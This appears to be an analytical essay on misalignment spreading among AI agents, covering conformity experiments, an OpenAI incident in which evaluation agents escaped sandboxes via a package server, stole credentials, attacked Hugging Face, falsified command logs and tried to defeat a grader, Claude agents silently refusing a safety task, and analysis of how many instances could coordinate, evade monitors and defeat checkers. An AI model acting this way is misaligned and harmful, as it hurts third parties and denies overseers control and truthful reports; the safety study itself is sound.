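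*Thought Virus* concerns word preferences and slight changes in accuracy, not goals. It matters for shared triggers mainly because the links between numbers and animals depend on the model. Copies of one model would all have the same hidden associations, but an agent running a different model could pass on the number without acquiring the bias. A person reading the messages would notice an unusual enthusiasm for the number 613 but not the associated animal bias.

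### Groups that settle on the wrong opinion

Conformity takes more than the single carrier that can start an epidemic, because an agent that follows the majority is little affected by one dissenter but may yield to thirty. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this in groups of 50 agents, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, ranging from gun control and gun rights to cats and dogs. At each step, one agent saw a list of what all the others supported and chose a side, with no memory of its own earlier choice.

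One formula described nearly all the models and topics. Let m be the first opinion's lead, which runs from −1 (everyone supports the second) to 1 (everyone supports the first). The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is then

P = ½{1 + tanh[k(m + h)]}

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number k measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own leaning. If k is above 1 and h is small enough, the group has two stable states and can remain for a long time in the one that its members wouldn't have chosen. When k is 2, for instance, this can happen even if each agent would pick its preferred side up to about 74 percent of the time in an evenly divided group.

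In groups of agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the starting majority affected the outcome on some topics but not others. Groups that started evenly split always settled on gender self-identification over biological sex classification, but when 90 percent of the agents started out favoring biological sex classification, almost every group stayed with it. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, every group ended up supporting renewables, whatever the starting split. By the formula, a group of Gemma agents could get stuck on the side opposite to their leaning for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 percent for a small Gemini model and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini.

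De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed sides. On the gender question, 35 of them were enough to switch a group of 50 to the other side, and the group kept its new position after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. On the most vulnerable topics, stubborn agents amounting to less than 10 percent of the group were enough to switch it. Larger groups looked no safer, because in tests with lists of up to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew, and the models' own leanings weakened.

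De Marzo and colleagues call these outcomes misaligned only in the sense that a group has settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. Supporting fossil fuels or preferring dogs isn't misalignment in the ordinary sense. The agents gave no reasons for their opinions, didn't act on them, and used little or no step-by-step reasoning. The experiment shows that a group can keep a position after the influence that caused it has gone, but not that a group of agents would agree to steal passwords because most of the others had.

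If it did carry over to conduct, conformity and a broadcast trigger could reinforce each other. A web page that misaligned enough agents in a team for an hour might leave the whole team misaligned even after the page's owner had repaired it. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested six methods of reducing conformity and found that those that made a model better at resisting peers who were wrong also made it worse at accepting correction from peers who were right.

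### From small groups to large deployments

The experiments make spread look easier than it would normally be. Papadopoulos and colleagues placed the first infection in a system prompt, where an outsider usually can't write. Most agents in the chains had no other task, could edit their own standing instructions and met one partner at a time. Even under these conditions, harmful ideologies failed on three of the six models they name in the coding test. They conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat, partly because attackers often have simpler options. For example, an attacker who compromises one agent in a team that shares a machine already has access to that machine, and a spammer on a public network can post the same message a thousand times.

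Tests in small groups can also underestimate how easily a payload would spread in larger ones. An agent in a team of six can infect at most five others, so a payload that works in less than 20 percent of contacts cannot raise R above 1. If a payload works in 5 percent of contacts and each carrier reaches ten other agents before something clears it, R is 0.5, and each introduction leads to only two infections in total, counting the first. If each carrier reaches forty, R is 2 with the same text and model, and in Gu and colleagues' model half of all agents end up carrying the payload. A company could therefore test a model in small teams, find no spread, and then raise R above 1 by connecting more agents to one another.

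Large populations also produce more altered versions of a message for selection to act on. In one experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues let the action payloads run for 20 hops and then compared the surviving versions with the originals. For two of the four payloads, some altered versions had become more infectious. In some, commands had become suggestions, and others now included the names of agents that had already accepted the text. The experiment had 20 meetings per hop. A network of 100,000 agents that each send ten messages a day would produce a million messages daily, though very few would contain anything that could spread.

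But in these experiments harmful content usually made a payload spread less well, so selection worked against it. The ideologies that drifted tended to become milder, because milder versions were easier for the next agent to accept. Without intervention, a large population of agents might therefore produce many catchphrases but few calls to revolt. The main exception is harm that looks like useful work. The payload that deleted files passed through 20 hops almost unchanged, presumably because agents took it for routine tidying and copied it exactly.

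On this evidence, a single message is unlikely to turn a large and varied population of agents against its operators. A more plausible danger is a self-copying trigger inside one organisation, where agents run the same model, trust each other's files and contact each other many times a day. A broadcast could start it in hundreds of instances at once, so copying would only need to sustain it after someone removed the source. The text may not need to be engineered, since OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board in July 2026 without anyone designing a payload for them.

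## What groups of agents did in the incidents of 2026

The message board that OpenAI's agents built in July 2026 began when one stuck agent asked for help. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

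*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. This was far too much to read, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. Other instances of Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the instances doing the analysis were misleading them. They noticed many mistakes in the analysis but no lies. Their counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than their descriptions of motives.

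### Notes on a package server

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness that the agent must exploit to retrieve a flag. The agents worked in separate sandboxes (sealed virtual computers) and were not permitted to access the internet. But they all downloaded software packages from the same internal server, and each could see traces of what the others had requested.

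Agents had already misused this server in training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that needed an unavailable file left a note there on 12 May, asking others to upload the file if they found it. Other agents discovered such notes the next day and began writing their own. By 26 May, some had used information from the notes to reach the internet.

An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased all the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

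### Five days in July

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents over the following days. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible, because the weakness it had to use could never reveal the flag. It had noticed that it could create folders on the package server and that other agents could see the folder names, so it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

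They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained a flag, so they could have submitted these and received full marks. But the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that a grader would check, and they spent the next several days trying to get around that check.

On 9 July, a new agent appeared on the board with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the new agent began assigning work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it.

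Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym attempts, which could show how the grader worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to make the company's servers disclose internal data. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, one agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, by the end of the attack agents had run code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

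At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once. All eleven main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these runs, but they don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the runs.

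### What the agents gave as reasons

The investigators' analysis agents examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. Most of the 100 gave several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
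| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. They are more confident that the agents knew they were doing something unintended, because they found no case of an agent deciding that the attack was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

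One agent noticed that another had apparently uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and declined to take part at all. A second agent kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete the company's servers. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the other agent obeyed.

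ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* mentions some well-behaved agents in OpenAI's account. But none of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues searched alerted a human, though between three and six considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to reach anyone, and they didn't look for a way.

### How many agents could have joined

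The response rate depends heavily on which agents one counts:

| Group of agents | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents in the test | Tens of thousands | At most about 3.5% |
| Agents that used the board by 13 July | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched, so the first row uses an assumed minimum of 20,000. On that assumption, more than 19,000 agents took the test without joining the attack, and almost none of them used the board. The 58 percent is lower than the 90 percent partly because some agents had finished before the attack began. Some agents counted as joining may have joined only briefly.

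Reach was low, but the response rate among the agents reached was very high. Those agents were not a random sample. They had found the board by searching the package server for a way around their task, so most were probably already looking for ways to cheat. An agent with a solvable task had little reason to look there. It is unknown how such an agent would have responded to the same messages, and the 90 percent figure is a poor guide.

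OpenAI had also removed some protections so that the test would measure the models' full capabilities. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity, and without the system prompts and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues didn't assess this, but they thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Classifiers would mainly have limited how far the agents got, while a system prompt might have changed what they tried to do.

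### The same impossible tasks

Three things could explain why so many agents acted alike: they had similar tasks, they had learned the same habits in training, and they were reading one another's messages.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. The agents that drove the incident also used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, which gave them time to try increasingly risky approaches.

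The agents chose Hugging Face partly because of the kind of work they were doing. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file searched the site with a user's exposed credential. On 26 May, agents in another research project found six more credentials and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July attack. Agents that need a dataset are likely to think of a popular website for datasets. Similarly, four instances of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company without any contact with one another.

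An impossible task doesn't force an agent to cheat, however. It can stop and report that the task is impossible.

### Habits learned in training

Around 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that training may have inadvertently strengthened some of the conduct behind the incident.

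Unauthorised messages between agents became more common during the same training run. OpenAI believes this came from multi-agent training, in which models learn to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them. One researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that this training could also explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions. The agents may have learned to defer to legitimate teammates and then done the same with agents they didn't know, but the investigators didn't test this idea.

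After OpenAI erased the first board, new agents had two boards running by the end of the second day of renewed testing. The agent that started the main board didn't know about the other one, which other agents had started about five hours earlier. This supports the explanation based on habits, because deleting the messages should have stopped the agents if they had been communicating only because they had read earlier messages.

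The two models also seem to have responded differently. The transcripts that mention the main board include 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from Sol, so Sol accounted for about 10 percent of the board's users. It accounted for only about 5 percent of the attackers, which implies that roughly 30 percent of the Sol instances on the board joined the attack, compared with roughly 60 percent of the internal model's. The percentages are rounded, and a larger share of the Sol instances may have finished before 11 July, so this is only weak evidence that the model affected whether an instance joined.

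It may be impossible to separate trained habits completely from influence between agents. According to OpenAI, the internal model was trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. If training rewarded agents for using messages that others had left in May, those messages helped shape the weights that every instance shared in July.

### Influence through the board

The timing of the attack is the best evidence that agents influenced one another. They had different tasks and start times, but participation among those on the board rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent on 11 July, soon after one agent showed that the method worked. Shared tasks and habits could have led many agents to Hugging Face over several weeks, but wouldn't have brought hundreds there on the same morning with the same credentials.

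Some agents also did things that didn't help with their own tasks. Those near the end of their budgets agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing but might teach the others something. One agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but others pressed it and it eventually agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were already close to zero. A habit of maximising one's own score doesn't easily explain this, although many of the volunteers believed they could no longer pass.

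OpenAI describes another agent that paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. A second agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Elsewhere, an agent wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. The board changed what agents like this one were trying to do, from passing one task to gaining access and credentials for a group. But it probably just gave many others a better way to do what they were already attempting.

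Because the agents wrote down their reasoning, Wijk and colleagues could sometimes distinguish copying from independent invention. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. About eight hours after that, another mailbox appeared, and within minutes an agent inspected it and deliberately copied the convention, which became common through copying.

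At least three agents also seem to have separately found ways to falsify the record of their own commands, but their methods didn't catch on. Then another agent published a ready-to-use version. By 13 July, about 7 percent of the agents in the transcripts had altered their records. As far as the investigators could see, these were small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive a grader they had imagined, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

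The board had 53 active agents after three hours and 76 after six, whereas an epidemic like those in the laboratory experiments would normally have grown faster and faster at this stage. The number rose sharply on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched more agents. Agents already on the board mostly couldn't contact those that hadn't found it, so new agents had to find it themselves. In this respect, the board was closer to a broadcast trigger than to a self-copying one, although its readers kept adding to the text.

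Sharing a model probably also helped the agents understand one another. Many messages were so compressed that an outsider would struggle to follow them, but agents often understood them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

### A refusal in a shared notebook

Agents can also influence one another to hold back, as the one that vetoed the email did. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a larger case, in which a group of Claude agents with a shared notebook was working on a controlled experiment to find new kinds of training data that make models misaligned. One agent reportedly wrote that it was uncomfortable with the task, and others read the note and refused as well. According to thezvi, Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones. Nobody at Anthropic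 noticed until a manual review of the notebook three days later. Webull also reports that the human operators had missed the refusals.

Whether this was misalignment is debatable. Under Anthropic's definition, which thezvi quotes, a model's reasoning is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should behave. Many reasonable people would be glad that a model hesitated to invent ways of corrupting other models. But researchers need to know about such methods to defend against them, and an agent that quietly leaves out part of a safety experiment can make the results misleading.

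thezvi objects less to the refusal than to the silence. On this view, Claude should be free to refuse but should say openly that it is doing so, and the episode was probably a failure of process, perhaps combined with a lack of trust. That seems the better reading. If the agents put their objections in a notebook that people could open, they weren't trying very hard to hide them.

How the refusal spread matters even if the refusal was justified. If ten agents refuse independently, their supervisor has roughly ten judgements that the task is wrong, though agents that share a model may make the same mistake. If nine of them refuse because they read the first one's note, the supervisor has only one judgement, which the other nine accepted. The notebook would look much the same in both cases. A bad reason for leaving out work, or an instruction to do something harmful, could also spread through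 the same file.

But this episode doesn't show that a harmful note would have spread as easily. An ethical objection fits much of what Claude learned in training, and in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, harmful content usually made a message spread less well. The agents might also have refused without the note, since they shared a model and a task. Giving the same task to new agents without the notebook would help settle this. If most of them also refused, the note mainly stated an objection the original agents would have reached anyway.

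### Accounts left for the next run

Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs of UK AISI's cybersecurity challenge. The instances had even less direct contact in this case. They used public code repositories and accounts that instances in other runs had created. A repository stays online after the run that made it ends, so a later instance can find and use it without exchanging messages with the instance that created it.

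An existing account saves an instance several steps, some of which it might have refused or failed to complete. If an instance in any of the nine runs misbehaved only because it found such an account, 21 percent overstates how often the model would misbehave in complete isolation. It may still be a fair estimate for real deployments, where instances do leave things behind on the internet.

Material that agents leave behind can also help a different model. Axios reports that in a separate OpenAI test, an internal model found signing-key material left by earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential.

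### Common cause and contagion

Strictly, an instance's conduct is contagious only if it leads another instance to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done. If both would have acted the same way without contact, a common cause is enough to explain their behavior. In the UK test, leftover accounts clearly made some actions easier, but it is unclear how many instances would have misbehaved without them. The same uncertainty applies to the notebook. The July incident provides much better evidence, and both common cause and contagion played a part in it.

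If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the number that joined the attack breaks down as follows:

20,000 × 6% × 58% ≈ 700

Six percent of the agents found and used the board, a share that depended mainly on causes they had in common: impossible tasks, large budgets, and a habit of probing their surroundings for a way to cheat. Of those, 58 percent joined the attack, a share that depended much more on what they read on the board. Because the two shares multiply, halving either would have halved the number of attackers.

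Without the board, many of the 1,200 agents would probably still have tried to cheat, each in its own way. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have reached alone. Common causes therefore produced many instances that were willing to misbehave, and contagion gave them a shared target and made them more capable. This supports part of Anderson's inference that when one instance becomes misaligned, others are likely to follow. But most of the agents that followed in July had already started looking for a way to cheat, so the incident can't show that one misaligned instance would make a population of well-behaved ones misbehave.

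A direct test would be to give the same impossible tasks to two groups of agents and let only one group read the board. Nobody can currently run this test on the internal model that led the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. The test would still be possible with GPT-5.6 Sol.

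## Whether many instances at once can replace one lasting goal

The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly wanted to pass a test, and each one's stake in the result ended with its run. But Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes how their research continued over several agent "lifetimes". Many short-lived agents can therefore do at least some of what older takeover arguments assigned to a single agent with a lasting goal, though how much depends on what the plan requires.

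### What persistence gives a plan

An agent that keeps one goal for months can wait for a good opportunity, build on its earlier steps, stay hidden in the meantime and learn from its mistakes. Running many instances at once provides some of these advantages much better than others.

Running many instances at once can often replace having one agent wait for an opportunity. Suppose that on any given day, one workplace in 1,000 has left an administrator's password where an agent could find it. An agent with a lasting goal in a single workplace would wait almost three years on average to find one. A thousand instances in 1,000 different workplaces have a 63 percent chance that at least one of them can find a password today. But some opportunities come only once. If a plan requires access to one company's next training run, which starts in March, instances that turn hostile only for a morning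 in January can't carry it out, however many there are.

A patient agent can also pass up poor opportunities. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research notes that an AI whose misaligned goal concerns only its current task may take bigger risks, because it can't wait. But models may not be very good at judging when to act. In April, Anthropic tested this on tasks that require a model to do something harmful on the side without a monitor noticing. When told to attempt only tasks where it was confident of success, Mythos Preview attempted just one in the first test, and succeeded unnoticed about 35 percent of the time. In a second test, the same instruction lowered its success rate. Newer models may do better, but patience would have helped this one less than the theory suggests.

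Instances need a record of earlier steps to build on them. A thousand instances that can't see one another's work will each take the first step, and none will reach the second any sooner. If they share a folder or a message board, the record can remain after the instance that wrote it has ended.

Harmful attempts are harder to conceal when many instances make them. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of attracting attention, a single attempt will probably go unnoticed, but the chance that 1,000 independent attempts all go unnoticed is about 1 in 23,000. Simultaneous misalignment of many instances is therefore best suited to harm that is complete before anyone can react.

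A large group can tolerate more mistakes than a single agent if its members can report what happened, because the others can then avoid repeating them. Some OpenAI agents set up trip-wires that would send information about the scorer to the message board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. Others risked their own tasks in experiments that, according to Wijk and colleagues, a lone agent couldn't have run.

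### How harms combine

Some harms add up across instances. If 1,000 instances each steal 500 customer records, they steal 500,000 in total, whether or not they know about each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a harmless equivalent, in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A team running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, at a roughly constant rate. Agents working separately on assigned sections found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. Much of the difference came from the team's freedom to search outside those sections, and in the code that both groups examined, they used similar amounts of computation per flaw. Anderson points out that in a real attack, working in parallel also allows more actions before the defenders respond.

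Other harms need only one success. Once somebody has copied a model's weights out of a company, for example, a second theft adds little. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one success about 63 percent of the time, and 3,000 attempts about 95 percent of the time. In this example, a plan that would almost certainly fail if one instance tried it once will probably work if enough instances try it.

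Some harms require many actors at once. Hammond and colleagues (2025), quoted in the threat catalogue PromptRiskDB, give the example of distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many weak computers together send a website so much traffic that it stops working. For this kind of harm, correlation matters more than the average rate of misbehaviour. The two populations of 10,000 instances in the earlier example both averaged two failures a day. If a service breaks down when 500 instances attack it at once, it would be safe from the population whose members fail independently, but the population with a shared trigger would break it about once every year and a half.

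Many instances can do harm together without being hostile. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth, and each began sending requests up to 30 times a second to get its own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Breadth helps least with serial plans, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the limit. If a fraction s of the work has to be done in sequence and n workers share the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

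1/[s + (1 − s)/n]

If half the work in a plan has to be done one step at a time, ten instances can finish it 1.8 times as fast as one, and a million can finish it just under twice as fast. A plan that would take one instance 20 hours would therefore take more than 10 hours with any number of instances, so they could not finish it if the operator stopped every affected instance after eight hours.

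Amdahl's law also assumes that coordination takes no time. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, the older models merged a smaller share of their code as the groups grew. Some newer models avoided the problem by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared a lot of code and merged most of it.

A serial plan may be difficult because its steps are unlikely to succeed, rather than because they are slow. Copies can then help enormously, but only if they share their progress. Suppose a plan has three quick steps, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and each instance gets one try at each step:

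| Who attempts the plan | Chance that someone completes it |
|---|---|
| One instance | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 instances, each working alone | 0.1% |
| 1,000 instances that share each success | More than 99.9% |

In the last row, the first instance to complete a step tells all the others, so 1,000 instances attempt the next one. The attack on Hugging Face went roughly like this, with different agents completing different steps. The example shows why a message board could matter more than another thousand agents. But the last two rows assume that the instances' attempts are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model.

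### Copies that fail together

Suppose that 1,000 instances attack the same target, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, but they think of only ten methods between them. A hundred instances try each method, and those hundred either all succeed or all fail. The chance that at least one instance succeeds is then about 1 percent, compared with 63 percent if all the attempts were independent. The thousand attempts are equivalent to ten independent ones, as the formula for correlated forecasters predicts. If every instance tried the same method, they would be no more likely to succeed than a single instance.

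With ten methods at each step, the same limit lowers the chance that a group sharing all its successes completes the three-step plan from near certainty to about 0.09 percent.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies often think of the same few things. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half chose to build either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In the search for security flaws, however, agents on the team specialised in different kinds of flaw and built their own tools. So communication can make copies more varied, but doesn't always.

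Having many instances also helps because targets differ in their defences. If a thousand instances each work inside a different company, a method that fails at one company may work at another. Having many instances is therefore more useful for finding the weakest of many targets than for breaking into a single well-defended one.

Once one instance finds a method that works, the similarity between instances becomes an advantage, because it can pass the method to others that understand it immediately and can use it equally well. Sharing the method adds nothing to a harm that needed only one success, but it can multiply a theft or make an attack by many actors possible.

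### Shared stance and shared goal

A page might convince 1,000 instances to put success above the rules. They would then share a stance but not a goal, because each would want to succeed at its own job. Philosophers call a goal like this indexical, since "my task" refers to something different for each instance. If the page instead convinces them that a certain company's secrets must come out, they all want the same outcome, and each would be satisfied if another achieved it. They then have a reason to help one another, while instances that each want to succeed at their own job may have a reason to fight.

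Anthropic saw such fights when it told three instances of the same model to convert the same piece of software, each into a different programming language, without telling them about the others. With every model tested, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours.

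Agents with separate goals can also act together if the same act serves all of their goals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's prices to the penny without one, by watching a public list.

The July incident was closer to the pricing game than to the fight over languages. Each agent was trying to get its own passing score, but they all believed that the same scorer was the obstacle, so any way to defeat it would help them all. According to Cotra, many then also helped their peers or the "swarm" when this did nothing for their own task. By then, some had something close to a shared goal, which was not part of their original stance.

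A capable attacker could write a trigger that supplies both the goal and the plan. In its April document, Anthropic warns that poisoned training data could contain detailed instructions on what to do and how to coordinate. It thinks a model following such instructions would be better at getting past safeguards than one that became misaligned by accident. Instructions on a web page should have the same effect, although a person could find them more easily.

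### Coordination without communication

Suppose the page tells its readers to act together but doesn't say when, and that they can't contact one another. Each has to guess what time the others will choose. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people in this position look for an obvious answer, such as noon. Instances of one model have an advantage over people, because each can reason that the others have the same weights and have read the same text. Whatever seems obvious to one instance will probably seem obvious to the rest.

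In one of Anthropic's game-building runs, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". At least 35 percent of all pairs of agents therefore chose the same name, although they could have picked almost any name. An instance that had to choose a meeting place could do fairly well by assuming that the others would choose as it did.

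In theory, this kind of reasoning can even replace trust. In a game where two players each choose to cooperate or betray, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. When the other player's choice is held fixed, betraying always scores higher. But if the players are exact copies with the same information, they will make the same choice, so both get 3 points or both get 1, and cooperating is better. Decision theorists disagree about whether this argument is sound, since neither player's choice causes the other's.

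Anthropic's agents didn't behave as they should have according to the argument. In a repeated version of the game where they could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and all betrayed at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

The reasoning also fails when instances know different things. One may have noticed a monitor that the others haven't. None of them knows how many others have read the page, and whether acting is worthwhile may depend on that number. If an attack needs 500 instances and anyone who joins a smaller one gets caught, each instance has to believe that at least 499 others have read the page and believe the same. A hundred instances that have read identical text but don't know how many they are might all sensibly do nothing.

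Communication only partly solves this. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that each knew privately favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

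Some plans require instances to do different things, which is harder when the instances are identical. The 18 agents that chose the same branch name, for example, had collided rather than coordinated. To divide up work without communicating, identical instances need a way to differ, such as a task number or a random choice. If only about one instance in 1,000 should act, each could act with a probability of 0.1 percent.

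Models have trouble performing an action at a specified low rate. Anthropic tested this with a harmless action. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could do it when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness and when they had a specific method for producing it, while Mythos Preview did worse. In more realistic conditions, without either kind of help, the rate fell to zero for every model tested. So if copies had to leave a task to a randomly chosen few, the task might not get done.

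### Coherence and severity

Anthropic's April document gives four reasons coherent misalignment is likely to do more damage than context-dependent misalignment. These reasons are generally good, but a widely shared trigger weakens some of them.

The best opportunities for serious harm are rare. A model that is misaligned on most inputs will be misaligned when one arises, whereas a model that turns hostile only on a few odd inputs probably won't be. With a shared trigger, though, the odds depend on how many contexts contain it. If one context in 10,000 offers a serious opportunity, a trigger that appears in 50 contexts has about a 0.5 percent chance of coinciding with one. A trigger that appears in 50,000 contexts will coincide with about five.

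Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, doubts that misalignment would coincide with an opportunity to do harm mainly by luck. The opportunity itself could be the trigger, so that a model behaves well until it has the leverage to gain a lot by behaving badly. Mowshowitz therefore finds little comfort in misalignment that depends on context and suspects that it may even be the more dangerous kind. Anthropic partly agrees, granting that a model may be more inclined to commit a harmful act when the situation looks like a good opportunity for it.

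This is a strong objection to treating context-dependent misalignment as mild, but it supports a different scenario from simultaneous misalignment. If gaining leverage is the trigger, instances will become misaligned one at a time, as each gains it. They would become misaligned together only if many gained leverage at once, for instance because a company gave all its agents new permissions on the same day.

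Anthropic's second reason is that a coherent agent's small moves in different contexts can add up to something catastrophic. This is almost as true of instances that share a trigger, as Anthropic implies by making an exception for such triggers. The remaining difference is that a coherent agent can spread its moves over months.

The argument about training is stronger. A coherently misaligned model has probably shown its misalignment during training, where graders penalised whatever they noticed. If it is still misaligned afterwards, it is likely to be careful about showing it. An instance that first becomes misaligned when it reads a strange page has never had that misalignment penalised, and may state its goals openly. That would make it easier to stop, which is a disadvantage of relying on many instances at once.

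The last of the four is about supervision. A model that rarely misbehaves can still be used to check other agents' work, as long as the checker and the worker fail independently. Suppose each is misaligned in one job out of 1,000. If they fail independently, both will be misaligned in one job out of a million. Now suppose all the failures come from a paragraph that appears in one job out of 100 and misaligns a tenth of the instances that read it. The worker reads the paragraph, and so does the checker while reviewing the work. Each is still misaligned in one job out of 1,000, but both are misaligned in one job out of 10,000, a hundred times as often as if they failed independently.

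### Whether groups become more ambitious

Misalignment in many instances at once would be more alarming if groups tended to acquire the large, lasting goals that their members lacked. Mallen calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky" because they give an instance a reason to recruit others, which the wish to finish a current job does not. So even if such goals arise very rarely, perhaps when somebody gives an agent an unusually ambitious task, they may be the ones that spread.

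In Mallen's most worrying version, the instance first starts a rogue deployment, meaning copies of the model that run on the company's computers but that the company doesn't control. From there it secretly changes other instances' prompts and memory files, or tampers with the servers that run them. Tampering with the servers could change a model's behaviour without leaving any text in its context for a person to read.

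Anderson extends the argument to groups and describes three processes. The first is formation, in which an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to form a group because it is less likely to succeed alone. The second is drift. If members sometimes pick up new goals, the more ambitious ones give their holders more reason to spread them. The third is selection, in which monitoring or accidents destroy some groups and those with the most persistent and covert goals survive.

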